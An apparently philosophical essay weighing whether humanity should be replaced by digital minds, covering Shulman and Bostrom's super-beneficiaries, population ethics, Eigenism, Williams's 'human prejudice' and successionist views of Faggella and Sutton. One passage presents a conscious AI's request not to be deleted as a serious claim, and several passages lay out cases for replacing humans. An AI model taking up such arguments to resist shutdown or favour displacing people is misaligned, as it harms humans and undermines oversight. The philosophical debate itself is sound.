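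### How could a digital mind get more from less?

In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" as an objection to utilitarianism, the theory that people should produce as much welfare as possible. The monster gains far more welfare from consuming things than others lose by giving them up, so utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life. But he pointed out that a population can easily be millions of times larger, which raises much the same problem.

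In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that engineers could one day build utility monsters, which they call super-beneficiaries. They describe nine ways in which digital minds might derive more welfare from resources than humans do.

Three of these concern numbers, upkeep and speed. Software can be copied almost instantly, whereas a human pregnancy takes nine months. Digital minds would need no food, housing or medicine. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds could run much faster than brains, since computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire.

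Two others concern pleasure. Boredom, hunger and tolerance limit human enjoyment because pleasure evolved to steer behaviour, and designers could loosen those limits in the minds they build. They might also create pleasures stronger than any a human brain can produce. An animal can lose all its future offspring in a few moments in a fire, but no single meal can add nearly as many. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, and a designed mind could have pleasures as intense as those pains.

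Some philosophers think welfare consists in getting what one wants. Digital minds could have desires that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist, or perhaps desires much stronger than any human's. Others think it consists of goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, all of which a digital mind might have to a superhuman degree. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient at producing welfare, since much larger or smaller ones might do better.

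Some of these advantages are weaker than they look. David Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, points out that rapid copying would produce more digital minds but not make any of them more efficient. Shulman and Bostrom say that running a mind twice as fast would at first need nearly twice the hardware, so each unit of hardware would produce about as much experience as before. Speed would still let an existing mind benefit from extra wealth in a way that humans can't.

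Mathers also finds little evidence in the paper that digital minds would need fewer resources to stay alive. A mind that never tired of a pleasure might repeat it endlessly and do nothing else, which would be a poor life if a good life needs a balance of different goods. He also doubts that it makes sense to say one creature's greatest pleasure is more intense than another's.

These objections weaken the case but don't defeat it. Shulman and Bostrom need digital minds to have only one large advantage that counts under the correct theory of welfare. Needing far fewer resources to live would be enough under nearly all such theories, provided that the minds had any welfare at all.

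### Would a small human share be enough?

Shiller offers to keep a token number of humans, which suggests a compromise. Suppose humans get 1 unit of welfare from each unit of resources and digital minds get 1,000.

| Humans' share of resources | Total welfare per unit of resources | Percentage of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 999.9 | 99.99% |
| 1% | 990 | 99% |
| 50% | 500.5 | 50.05% |
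| 100% | 1 | 0.1% |

On the total view, replacing humans completely is still better than leaving them 0.01% of the resources, but by no more than 0.01%. This would be true even if digital minds were a billion times as efficient as humans, because they would still have the other 99.99% of the resources.

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the same division would be about 99.99% as good as full replacement on the total view, which agrees with the table. From an ordinary human perspective, they think it might be more than 90% as good as humans keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich.

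Mathers complains that they never explain the second figure. They presumably mean that extra wealth helps people less as they get richer. In that case the figure depends on how much the economy grows. If resources grew a millionfold, 0.01% would be a hundred times what humanity has today. If they grew only tenfold, it would be a thousandth, and most people would starve. Mathers adds that Bostrom had earlier suggested that people might find new, expensive ways to reach very high levels of well-being. Humans left with a tiny share might then miss out on a great deal of well-being, even in a rich world.

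The compromise is attractive to anyone who is unsure which moral theory is right. Suppose someone mostly believes the total view but gives a probability q to a view on which human survival matters greatly. Score the options on each view from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. On the total view, full replacement scores 1 and sharing scores 0.9999. On the other view, replacement scores 0 and sharing, using Shulman and Bostrom's estimate, scores 0.9. Sharing then has the higher expected score if:

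0.9q > 0.0001(1 − q)

This is true whenever q is more than about 0.011%, or one in 9,000, so a very small doubt about the total view is enough to save humanity. Sharing also does better than giving humans everything unless that doubt is very large, with q above about 91%.

The weak point is that scoring both views from 0 to 1 assumes that equally much is at stake on each. A believer in the total view could object that a hundredth of one per cent of an enormous future is still an enormous loss. Measured in welfare, each unit of resources that humans keep produces 1 instead of 1,000, a loss of 999. Someone who gave the two views equal probability would then keep that unit for humans only if this was worth more than 999 units of welfare on the other view. If q were 1%, it would have to be worth about 99,000.

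Neither theory provides a way to compare its values with the other's. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that the answer depends on how one handles this kind of uncertainty. Under some methods, even someone who thought it unlikely that digital minds should get everything would have to give them everything. They find it more plausible to reserve something for humans, and they also defend sharing as a way to avoid conflict. That second argument doesn't require comparing the theories, but it is persuasive only while each side can hurt the other.

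The bargain would be hard to keep. Digital minds that copied themselves freely could soon outvote humans, then change the tax system and property law. An equal basic income for every citizen might fall below what a human needs to survive. Mathers replies that states already pay disabled people extra benefits because they need more, and could pay humans more for the same reason. This may solve the income problem, but it would not stop digital minds from outvoting humans.

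Shulman and Bostrom suggest restrictions that people would accept if they could copy themselves too, such as making anyone who creates duplicates share a single vote with those duplicates. Humans might also design digital minds to want to keep the bargain. It is unclear whether this would be fair to the minds, or whether each generation would design its successors to want the same.

### Killing, dying out, or neither

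The total view is only one theory about how to compare populations of different sizes. The others can give different answers, depending on what the successors' lives would be like. Suppose the resources that support one human life worth 50 units of welfare could instead support either ten digital minds with splendid lives worth 100 each, or a thousand with lives barely worth living, at 2 each.

| View | One human at 50 | Ten minds at 100 | A thousand minds at 2 | Verdict |
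|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 50 | 1,000 | 2,000 | Replace humans with either group, by killing if that gives the greatest sum |
| Average | 50 | 100 | 2 | Replace humans with the splendid minds only, by ceasing to have children |
| Critical-level, with the level at 20 | 30 | 800 | −18,000 | Replace humans with the splendid minds only, by killing if that gives the greatest sum |
| Strict person-affecting | No value in creating new lives | No value in creating new lives | No value in creating new lives | No reason to replace humans |

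On the total view, a death is bad because it deprives the victim of the rest of their life. But if that person would have had 20 more units of welfare and the same resources could give digital minds 400, a strict utilitarian has no objection in principle to killing the person painlessly. In practice, such killing would cause terror and probably war, and a mistake about whether the machines could feel would be irreversible. Letting humans die out over a century would forgo relatively little welfare if the successors' civilisation then lasted for billions of years. People who combine the total view with a right to life can't accept killing at all, and are left with Shiller's policy.

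On the average view, the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare. If the average covered only those alive at a given moment, killing everyone below it would raise it, so the more plausible version covers all lives ever lived. Once there were enough digital minds at 100, the average would be close to 100. Having human children would lower it slightly, but so would killing a human. The killing would cut short a life already in the average, and the extra minds at 100 would hardly raise it. Parfit pointed out the odd consequence that whether people should have children today could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

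On the critical-level view, a life improves the world only by the amount its welfare exceeds a fixed level. If that level were 20, a thousand barely happy minds would make the world much worse, although each would be glad to be alive. If the level were 60, a human life with a welfare of 50 would also make the world worse, and people would have a reason to stop having children even if no successor were available.

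Strict person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan was that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. On these views, killing humans would be bad for them, and nobody would suffer by never coming into existence, so welfare gives no reason to replace humans. But these views also give no reason to object to extinction if everyone freely chose to have no children.

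Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict view of this kind gives no reason to prevent climate change from harming people not yet born, since different policies will lead to different people being born. They think a milder view, which gives existing people extra weight but not absolute priority, would have wider appeal. But on that view, enough happy successors could still outweigh the interests of existing humans. Mathers replies that someone can deny that creating happy people has value without accepting that every improvement must be better for somebody. That person could care how well off future people will be without wanting there to be more of them.

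Person-affecting views protect humans much less once digital minds exist and have interests of their own. Conklin (2023), in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, argues that people should not create such minds, even if there is some duty to do so. She argues that a growing population of them would use up rare metals and damage the environment, endangering both humans and the minds themselves. This assumes that technology will stay roughly as wasteful as it is now. If the minds could recycle their hardware, her argument would support only limiting their numbers.

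People can also value humanity for more than its members' welfare. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes a conservative view on which people should preserve existing things of value, including humanity, and not simply exchange them for something better. Few museums, for example, would destroy a Rembrandt to make room for two slightly better paintings. The comparison supports keeping some humans, but not any particular number.

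### The Repugnant Conclusion and *Eigenism*

In the table, the total view ranks a thousand barely happy minds above ten splendid ones. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. However good the lives in one population are, the total view ranks a large enough population of lives barely worth living above it, because the larger population has more total welfare. In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) compares a billion humans living deeply fulfilled lives with a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living. The AIs have more total welfare if each has more than one hundred-thousandth of a human's welfare.

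Some philosophers accept the conclusion and distrust their intuitions about such large numbers. For those who can't accept it, the conclusion is a strong objection to replacing humans with huge numbers of minds that each need few resources. The objection doesn't apply to Shiller's proposal, because the successors he proposes would have better lives than humans do.

MacAskill and Christian Tarsney try to avoid this conclusion in *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026). As MacAskill summarises the theory, near-duplicates of existing lives add less and less value, and their total contribution approaches a limit. A few humans might then be worth keeping, because they would add more variety than another copy of a digital mind. But if digital minds could be more varied than humans, as Shiller expects, the theory would still give digital minds most of the resources.

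Hendrycks departs further from impartiality. He proposes that an individual or a community should weigh each being's welfare by how much of its own pattern that being carries, meaning its memories, relationships, values and history. The value of an outcome is:

S = Σ c(i) · w(i)

Here w(i) is the welfare of being i, and c(i) is its connectedness, the fraction of the pattern it carries. Beings that carry the same piece of information split the credit for it equally, so a million people who know the same song get a millionth each, and the only person who remembers a language gets full credit for that memory. The rule comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's method for dividing credit for a joint achievement.

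Suppose the members of a human community carry its entire pattern and each has a welfare of 50, so S is 50. An almost unlimited number of AIs are then added, each with a welfare of 1, which carry only the general knowledge and language that make up 10% of the pattern. Nearly all the credit for that part goes to the AIs, and S falls to 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 1, or 45.1. Adding more AIs can't raise their contribution above 0.1. Hendrycks concludes that this method of counting prevents replacement.

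His derivation covers only newcomers who are less happy than the existing community. If the AIs had a welfare of 5,000 each, S would rise to 545. If they then replaced the humans completely, S would be 500, still ten times its value for the human community alone. *Eigenism* therefore blocks replacement by masses of barely happy minds, but not necessarily by utility monsters. Hendrycks says a distant monster would have no connection to the community. But an AI trained on human writing would carry some of humanity's pattern, and if it were a thousand times as happy as a human, a share of just over a thousandth would be enough.

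Sharing credit among copies also has troubling results. Hendrycks compares deleting 999 of a thousand identical AIs to closing browser tabs. By the same arithmetic, if all thousand were in agony, their suffering would count no more than that of one. He admits he has no final formula for connectedness, so a better one might avoid this result.

The theory also discounts strangers and people in the distant future, since they carry less of the pattern. Hendrycks considers this an advantage, because it explains why parents may save their own child first and why nobody has to sacrifice the present to a remote future. But the discount makes the value of a life depend on who is judging it. A community of AIs that applied the same formula to its own pattern could give humans as little weight as humans give to strangers. If it had the power, it could then replace humans without violating the theory.

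## May humans put their own kind first?

Hendrycks offers communities a formula for favouring their own, but most people who care more about humans than about other beings don't have one. Many could give no reason except that humans are their own kind. The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought they needed no other reason, and defended them in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, three years after his death.

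### Important to whom?

Williams begins by denying that the universe has a point of view. Christian humanists used to think that humans stood high in creation because God had become one of them. Without a God to rank them, Williams argues, humans are neither important nor unimportant in the scheme of things, but they are still important to one another. According to *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016), Williams finds this unsurprising because ethics comes from humans and much of it is naturally about them. Williams claims only that "human beings matter more to us", not that they matter more in any absolute sense.

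On this view, "it's a human being" can be a reason that rests on no further reason. When rescuers hear that people are in a burning building, they send all the help they can without first asking what those people are capable of.

Williams argues against personists, who think that what counts is being a person, not being human. He asks them why a person's abilities should matter. If they answer that people value those abilities, then people value humanity too. If they answer that the abilities are simply better, they have brought back the ranking they thought they had given up, and they imagine that human abilities are "being cheered on by the universe".

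In his teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, the philosopher Ned Hettinger replies that personists need no cosmic viewpoint either. The judgement that humans are not more important is also a human judgement, and someone can take the badness of suffering as a starting point in ethics. Grau concedes much of this. He says Williams would have no real argument with someone who valued reason and feeling but not humanity as such, and would only point out that this person's values had no firmer foundation than Williams's own. So Williams's essay defends people who already care about humanity against the charge of confusion, but gives other people no reason to start caring about it.

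The Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu thinks this makes reasons depend too much on what people happen to want. He objects that if parents did not care about their children, Williams would have to say they had no reason to care. But Williams held that people can have reasons to do whatever they would come to want by reasoning soundly from their present motives, and most parents who are indifferent could come to care in that way. And even if some reasons hold whatever anybody wants, one of them might be a reason for humans to care about humanity.

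Williams also attacks the idea of an ideal observer, which many philosophers use to explain impartiality. He thinks an observer who knew everything and took on everyone's suffering equally would live in "an unendurable nightmare" and would want to destroy the planet to end it. Singer and Savulescu answer that this would follow only if the observer ignored happiness. Grau doubts that any amount of happiness would make the experience bearable for a sane mind. He may be right, but a health minister can weigh the interests of millions of patients fairly without feeling their pain. Equal consideration can therefore still be the right standard for decisions, even if nobody could bear to be the ideal observer.

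### The well-meaning aliens

The essay ends with a science fiction story in which benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens come to Earth, study humans and decide that the world would be better without human prejudices. In the mild version, they would painlessly remove these prejudices and as many cultural peculiarities as necessary, while in the other they would remove humanity. Williams thought the only question left to ask then was "Which side are you on?", according to Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011).

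He suspected that personists would have to collaborate, because they could not be sure that any urge to resist was better than the kind of prejudice they condemned in others.

Singer accepted the challenge in a 2009 reply. He thought it far-fetched that a fair judge could ever find no alternative to removing humanity. But if removal really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he wrote, people should reject their "tribal instincts" and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right." His answer to Williams is easier to accept than Shiller's case because the aliens in it prevent great suffering, whereas Shiller's successors would mainly add happiness. Singer counts happiness too, though, so he could not dismiss Shiller's case on principle.

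Savulescu answered that people could resist out of self-interest, which sometimes gives a person better reason to desert than morality gives them to fight. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams had asked whether an impartial morality could justify resistance. Elsewhere in his essay, Savulescu allows that there might be reason to create "vastly superior lives" instead of continuing the human line.

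Personists have a better answer than either of these. They can hold that every self-aware being has a right not to be killed for the benefit of others. They could then fight the aliens without any special loyalty to humans, and would defend peaceful aliens just as firmly against a human invasion. Speaking of Research, a group that defends experiments on animals, makes a related argument. It expects moral aliens to recognise humans as fellow moral agents and leave them alone, much as science-fiction explorers obey a "prime directive" not to interfere. That argument protects only beings capable of morality, so it doesn't count against the experiments the group defends. A right not to be killed protects more beings, but it gives no grounds for objecting to Shiller's plan, in which the last humans die of old age. Someone who objects to that plan needs a reason to want humanity itself to continue.

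### Does the same reasoning excuse racism?

A white supremacist could borrow Williams's argument almost word for word. He could say that no race has special cosmic importance, but that white people matter more to white people. Williams invited the comparison by likening loyalty to one's species to the loyalty of an ethnic or cultural group that a stronger group wants to absorb. He respected such loyalties for the rich and particular lives they can support, but he knew that lies and "sheer violence" often come with them.

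Williams's main reply is that racists and sexists usually either discriminate without saying why or invent false reasons, for instance that women are less intelligent. People who favour humans do so openly, as when they speak of human rights, and don't look for a further reason. Savulescu calls this difference an accident. A racist could drop the false claims about intelligence and just say that he prefers his own race, and a humanist could claim that only humans have souls. Grau answers that Williams was describing how people actually think, not how they might. But a racist who gives no reasons is still a racist, and Williams himself admitted that favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite the difference.

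Williams also noted that oppressed people win their freedom by speaking for themselves, which animals will never do. This may explain why humans have never had to justify themselves to cows, but not why they should be excused from doing so. Nor does the point apply to conscious machines, which could speak for themselves as oppressed people do and ask why their pain counted for less than a human's.

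Savulescu later looked for a better answer in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016), which starts from favouritism that nearly everyone accepts. If you can save either your brother or two strangers from drowning, you may save your brother. But you may not save one stranger instead of two because that one belongs to your race. So only some relationships justify partiality. The philosopher John Cottingham's test is whether a form of partiality belongs in most plausible plans for a flourishing human life. Love of family passes this test and racial preference fails it. Pugh and colleagues worry that the test would make racism acceptable if racism turned out to help people flourish.

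They suggest that shared history could justify humans in putting their own kind first. Humans developed language, reasoning and morality together, through a biological and cultural past that no other species shared. To test how much this could justify, they change Williams's fire example. They think the rescuer must save the alien if one room contains a permanently unconscious human and the other contains a kindly alien with a mind as rich as a human's. They find it plausible that the rescuer may save the human if both rooms contain persons.

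Many people would probably disagree about the unconscious human. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* reviews studies in which people gave humans more protection than animals even when the animals were more mentally capable and the humans could no longer suffer. Like the robot experiments, these studies count against Kagan's claim that most people aren't speciesists, though they don't show that the participants were right.

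Shared history may separate loyalty to humanity from racism. A racist can also claim a shared history, but writing, numerals and farming passed back and forth between peoples, so no race developed them alone. Nations, however, have their own histories, and some philosophers defend a limited partiality towards compatriots for that reason.

Loyalty to humanity is therefore closer to patriotism than to racism, and like patriotism it has limits. Pugh and colleagues admit that their account needs more defence, and that Cottingham and the philosopher Samuel Scheffler doubt that partiality to a whole species makes sense. Shared history is also an awkward reason for excluding machines. An AI trained on human writing has taken in much of humanity's cultural past, though none of its biological past, and humans and AIs will share more history the longer they live together.

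### A permission, a duty or a licence

Partiality towards humans comes in different strengths. If a rescuer could save either a human or an alien from a fire, but not both, a permission to favour humans would let the rescuer save the human, though saving the alien would also be blameless. A duty to favour humans would make saving the alien a betrayal. A licence to ignore everyone else would let the rescuer leave the alien to burn even if no human were in the building.

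Only the licence amounts to human-only value. If humans have a permission or a duty to put their own kind first, the alien's death is still bad in itself, and anyone who can easily prevent it should. Parents, for example, have a duty to put their own children first, but they may not poison the neighbours' children to improve their own children's chances.

Hardly any defender of partiality claims an unlimited right to favour humans. Williams thought people had good reason to extend their sympathies to other animals. Grau finds the case for vegetarianism compelling and allows that an animal's moral status could sometimes equal or exceed a human's. Pugh and colleagues sketch an account on which people may favour humans only after meeting their stricter duties to non-human persons. McMahan doubts that species membership matters at all, and says that even if it did, it would justify doing only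 "marginally more" for humans.

A mild preference for humans would not stop someone who holds the total view from replacing humanity. Suppose people multiply human welfare by some number k before adding it to everyone else's. If digital minds got 1,000 times as much welfare as humans from the same resources, humans would keep nothing unless k was at least 1,000. But with a k that high, people would have to let 999 aliens suffer to spare one human the same pain, which is close to being allowed to ignore the aliens altogether.

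Parents would refuse to exchange their child for a happier one, or even for ten happier ones, but they can still think other children's pain is just as bad. Their loyalty doesn't work by giving their own child's welfare extra weight. Similarly, someone could refuse to exchange humanity for something better without discounting anyone's pain. Several philosophers have tried to explain what would justify that refusal.

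### Reasons for wanting humanity to continue

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal life but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He also considers the world of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people have become infertile and humanity is dying out. Nobody in that world dies early, yet Scheffler thinks people would lose heart, because so much of their work is for those who come after them. He concludes that in some ways the survival of strangers not yet born matters more to people than their own. In a commentary printed with his lectures, Susan Wolf suggests that people might recover a sense of purpose by caring for one another to the end.

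Scheffler's argument requires somebody to carry on what people have begun. Altered descendants could do that, and so could artificial "children" who cared about human projects. Successors with no interest in those projects would be little better than an empty planet. His argument also doesn't require humanity to last until the heat death of the universe. He discusses Alvy Singer, the boy in *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding. Audiences laugh at him, but they would not laugh if the end were a month away.

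The Oxford political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a conservative view like the one Mogensen describes. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he calls it "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value". People can value a thing as the particular thing it is or because of its relation to them. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate both attitudes. Most people would not let Michelangelo destroy his *David* to make a finer statue of Eve from the same stone. A family would not put down its arthritic old dog because a friend had offered a livelier puppy. Cohen thought both attitudes apply to humanity, which is valuable and is also "us".

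Of these philosophers, Cohen is the least welcoming to altered descendants. He would not want genetic engineers to remove every human fault, perhaps not even envy, because the faults are part of the creature that people cherish. He imagined a man gradually replacing the defective parts of his body and brain with perfect artificial ones, and called the scene "ghastly". Williams similarly worried that hoping to improve humanity is close to hating it. Pugh and colleagues reply that wanting to improve something differs from wanting to replace it, and that longer lives would preserve much of what people value in themselves. Despite his bias, Cohen accepted that a large enough gain could justify a replacement, though he thought people should still mourn what they had lost.

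Cohen's bias gives no reason to create artificial children, but once valuable ones existed, it would be a reason to keep them too. It may also depend more on history than he thought. If Michelangelo had finished the *Eve* yesterday and wanted to recut it today into something better, few would object. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) observes that people who want the best outcome can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as a value in its own right. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, relies instead on the pain of severing an attachment. That pain would explain why present people should not have to watch humanity end, but it would not rule out a plan that first taught people not to mind.

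Johann Frick argues in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that the human species has a value of its own, over and above the welfare of its members. Many people would similarly regret the loss of the last tigers even if no tiger suffered. Humanity has language, science, art and a sense of its own history, and Frick thinks the right response to something so valuable is to preserve it, not to produce as many humans as possible. He can therefore condemn extinction without accepting the total view, which favours creating ever more beings. The comparison with animals has some support in practice. *The Speciesism Debate* notes that conservationists already treat animals differently according to the group they belong to, though this does not show that they are right to do so.

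Altered descendants who kept these capacities would presumably keep humanity's value. Artificial beings with the same capacities might be just as valuable, but creating them would not save humanity, just as breeding a new kind of cat would not save the tiger. Frick's argument concerns humanity's survival rather than its power, so a few million people living comfortably under machine rule might satisfy it.

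The AI researcher Nina Panickssery appeals more directly to feelings about family. In *Why I am not a successionist*, she agrees that a theory that only biological humans have value would be hard to justify, but she opposes replacement because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits. She would not sterilise or kill her family to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. If human extinction were almost inevitable, she would want a worthy successor, but she would never choose one over human descendants.

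Her loyalty extends to descendants very different from herself, but not to artificial successors. She thinks she might agree to edit her own genes, one at a time, until she became her own remote descendant, if she could reflect on and endorse each change. To illustrate the case of artificial successors, she imagines chimpanzees that raise llamas for meat until the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The llamas would not be the chimpanzees' descendants, however good they were.

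Panickssery says biology gave her this preference. One commenter replies that biology also gave him an urge to hurt people who oppose him, which he works hard to suppress. An instinct therefore needs further endorsement before it can guide anyone. The same commenter thinks people could create beings they would love more than other humans. Adoption suggests he could be right, since parents love adopted children who are not genetically related to them, although they do not get rid of the children they already have when they adopt.

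*Bernard Williams* (2013) reproduces a summary of "The Human Prejudice" that ends by inviting people to consider "who might belong with 'us'". Savulescu imagines discovering that half of the people on Earth are made of silicon. Hardly anyone would care, and he takes this to show that species doesn't matter. Grau concludes instead that "human" in ordinary speech is not a biological term and would cover the silicon people too. If so, artificial children who grew up in human families might one day belong to humanity in Williams's sense, though a superintelligence in a data centre would have a much weaker claim.

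### Keeping one's place without proving it best

Some opponents of succession refuse to give any such reason. They think people may go on living, having children and running their own affairs because they want to, even if somebody could prove that another arrangement would be better. Similarly, a family may refuse to leave its house without proving that the house is the best use of the land.

Their critics answer that everyone else could make the same argument. The founders of an AI company could say they want to build a successor and owe nobody a proof that this is best. AI systems with their own desires could claim the whole reachable universe on the same grounds. If all parties may pursue what they want, the strongest will win, and humans may not be the strongest for long.

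This reply works against a right to do whatever one likes, but self-determination usually means the narrower right to govern one's own affairs. A company that builds something able to displace everybody has gone well beyond its own affairs. A conscious AI that asked people not to delete it would be making the same kind of claim as the family in the house, and people who make that claim for themselves would have to take the AI's seriously. A demand for the galaxy, whether from an AI or from humans, would be a different kind of claim. The narrower right therefore supports human survival and human control over human affairs, but not permanent human rule over every star.

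One commenter on *Why I am not a successionist* proposes giving people with ordinary values everything within a billion light-years, and giving the rest of the universe to those who want to maximise impartial value. Another commenter puts the limit of what anyone can reach closer to 10 billion light-years than 45 billion. On that figure, people with ordinary values would keep about a thousandth of the reachable volume, so the impartial side would give up very little, much as in Shulman and Bostrom's scheme for sharing resources. But some disagreements are about what happens in the other side's territory. A third commenter observes that filling one part of the universe with vegans cannot make up for factory farms in another.

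A right to refuse also does not protect people who keep agreeing. They could lose their influence gradually, as Kulveit and his colleagues fear, without anyone violating their rights.

If succession requires consent, someone must decide whose consent is enough. One person could stop it if the decision had to be unanimous, but under majority rule the minority could lose their species in a vote. Humans could pose this danger as well as machines. A commenter on Panickssery's post imagines that most humans might one day regard having an unenhanced child as abuse and forbid it. Later generations, who have the most to lose, cannot vote. If everybody alive freely decided to have no children, the choice would not violate their self-determination, but Cohen and Frick would still think that something valuable had been lost.

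### Many goods and no single scale

Sigal Samuel, whose Vox article introduced successionism to many readers, favours a pluralist humanism. Pluralists believe in several basic goods, such as love, freedom, knowledge and beauty, which often conflict and can't be measured on a common scale. Pluralism casts doubt on the successionist's premise that a much better future is available, because a successor with more pleasure or intelligence might have less of something else, and nobody could add up the gains and losses.

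Pluralism helps less if the successor would have more of every good, as Shulman and Bostrom think a digital mind might. It also does not rank a human future above a machine one. If the two cannot be compared, people may choose the human future but have no duty to. A pluralist would also have some reason to welcome new kinds of mind that brought new goods into the world, so pluralism conflicts both with valuing only what is human and with replacing humanity.

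The philosopher Shannon Vallor offers a reason to value human control. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), she takes up the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's idea of "autofabrication". On this view, humans have no finished nature, so they have to keep deciding what to become, and nobody else can do this for them. This reason would hold even if machines made better decisions. But it doesn't count against change, since a transhumanist could say that redesigning the human body is autofabrication too. Artificial minds that had to decide what to become would also have the same claim to decide for themselves.

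### What the public thinks

The psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber published an early study of attitudes to human extinction in 2019. Their 2,507 participants came from the British and American public and from British universities. Adapting a question of Parfit's, they described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants ranked the three and then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and everyone. Those who chose the second thought that extinction was uniquely bad, beyond the number of deaths. The researchers varied the story, with these results in one of their British samples:

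| Version of the story | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% |
| Catastrophe makes people infertile but kills nobody | 47% |
| Catastrophe kills people, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% |
| Catastrophe kills people, but any survivors would go on to a utopian future | 77% |

Participants wanted to prevent extinction, but most who read the basic version thought mainly about the deaths. The infertility version comes closest to Shiller's proposal, and about half of those who read it saw a special loss in the end of humanity. None of the versions included a successor, so the study does not show how many people would have felt consoled by one.

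More recent polling has focused on control. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64% thought developers should either never build superhuman AI or wait until they had proved it safe and controllable. Only about 5% favoured developing it as fast as possible. These answers don't show what people think of replacement itself, which *The standard case for delaying AI* distinguishes from the harm to people alive at the time. Someone may want to delay superintelligence only because they don't want to die, and have no objection to a machine civilisation a thousand years from now.

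## Are there goods beyond human reach that oblige us to make way?

Daniel Faggella wants humanity to have a successor because of what minds can become, whether or not it makes them happier, so he could grant that nobody can yet add up the welfare of machines. He describes consciousness as a flame that humans merely carry. He wants to grow "potentia", a Latin word for power that he takes from the philosopher Spinoza and uses for the whole range of abilities by which living things persist and act on the world. Over the course of evolution, these abilities have come to include sight, language, love and science.

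Faggella compares humans with horseshoe crabs, which have existed for more than 400 million years. A horseshoe crab cannot conceive of music or physics, and if the crabs had been able to stop evolution at their own level, the world would have neither. Faggella thinks AI could one day be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond the crabs, so he sees the Eternal Hominid Kingdom as similar to a planet run for horseshoe crabs. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes him saying more bluntly that "dumb apes forever" would be "a dumbass ending for earth life".

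The argument makes three claims:

1. Some goods are higher than any that humans could have.
2. Successors would have them.
3. Humans have a duty to bring these goods about, and to make way if necessary.

Goods beyond human reach quite plausibly exist. Large gains in mental ability seem to have brought goods that simpler creatures could not imagine, and it would be a strange coincidence if humans could already reach the highest ones. But this argument extends a scale that humans made by ranking animals on abilities in which humans excel. Also, more sensory or mental equipment doesn't always bring more of the good it seems to serve. Mantis shrimps have about a dozen kinds of colour receptor and humans have three, yet in tests the shrimps are worse than people at telling colours apart.

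### Mill's judges

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed that one pleasure is higher than another if nearly everyone who knows both, and can enjoy both equally well, would refuse to give it up for any amount of the other. Mill thought such judges would prefer the pleasures of the mind to those of the body, and concluded that it is "better to be a human being dissatisfied than a pig satisfied". The pig might disagree, but it doesn't qualify as a judge because it knows only its own pleasures.

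In Faggella's comparison, humans are the pig. They haven't experienced the higher goods, so they can't rank those goods against human ones. A successor that had never lived as a human would also know only its own side. The best judge would be a person who had gradually grown into a far greater mind. But this person might remember human friendship without still being able to enjoy it as a human does, and Mill required judges to be able to enjoy both sides. The change might also have altered the person's preferences without improving them. A fentanyl addict has known life with and without the drug and keeps choosing the drug, but few people would accept the addict's verdict.

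People can learn from others about things they cannot experience. Someone born colour-blind has good reason to believe that red exists, because many independent witnesses agree about it and can use it to sort ripe fruit from unripe, which anyone can check by tasting. Humans could similarly confirm that a machine had abilities they lacked, but not that using those abilities was worth more than a human life, because their only evidence for that would be the machine's own testimony.

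Mill's test does not show that human life is better than a horseshoe crab's either, because nobody knows what the crab's life is like, or whether it is like anything. People are sure of the ranking on other grounds, and Faggella can say that the same grounds favour minds above the human level. But he also relies on human judgement when he defines a worthy successor as an intelligence so capable and wise that "you would gladly prefer" it to humanity as the guide of life's future. A crab could not make that judgement about humanity. If humans can't understand a successor's goods well enough to prefer them, nobody can apply the definition. If they can, the comparison with crabs exaggerates the gap between humans and the successor.

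Faggella could answer that people can trust what they don't understand, as parents may trust a grown child whose work they can't follow. But those parents have known the child for twenty years and understand most of what the child cares about.

### The age of design

If no human can judge, perhaps the history of the universe can guide us, as Richard Sutton suggested to Patel. Sutton admitted that his usual reasons for welcoming AI, such as pride in finding out how intelligence works, were human-centred. He then proposed to "take the point of view of the universe". Dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets and planets to life, and life is now giving rise to designed entities. Humans, animals and plants are replicators, so people can make intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works. In the "age of design", minds will understand intelligence well enough to change it at will,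 and AIs will design other AIs. Sutton thinks people should be proud of starting this transition.

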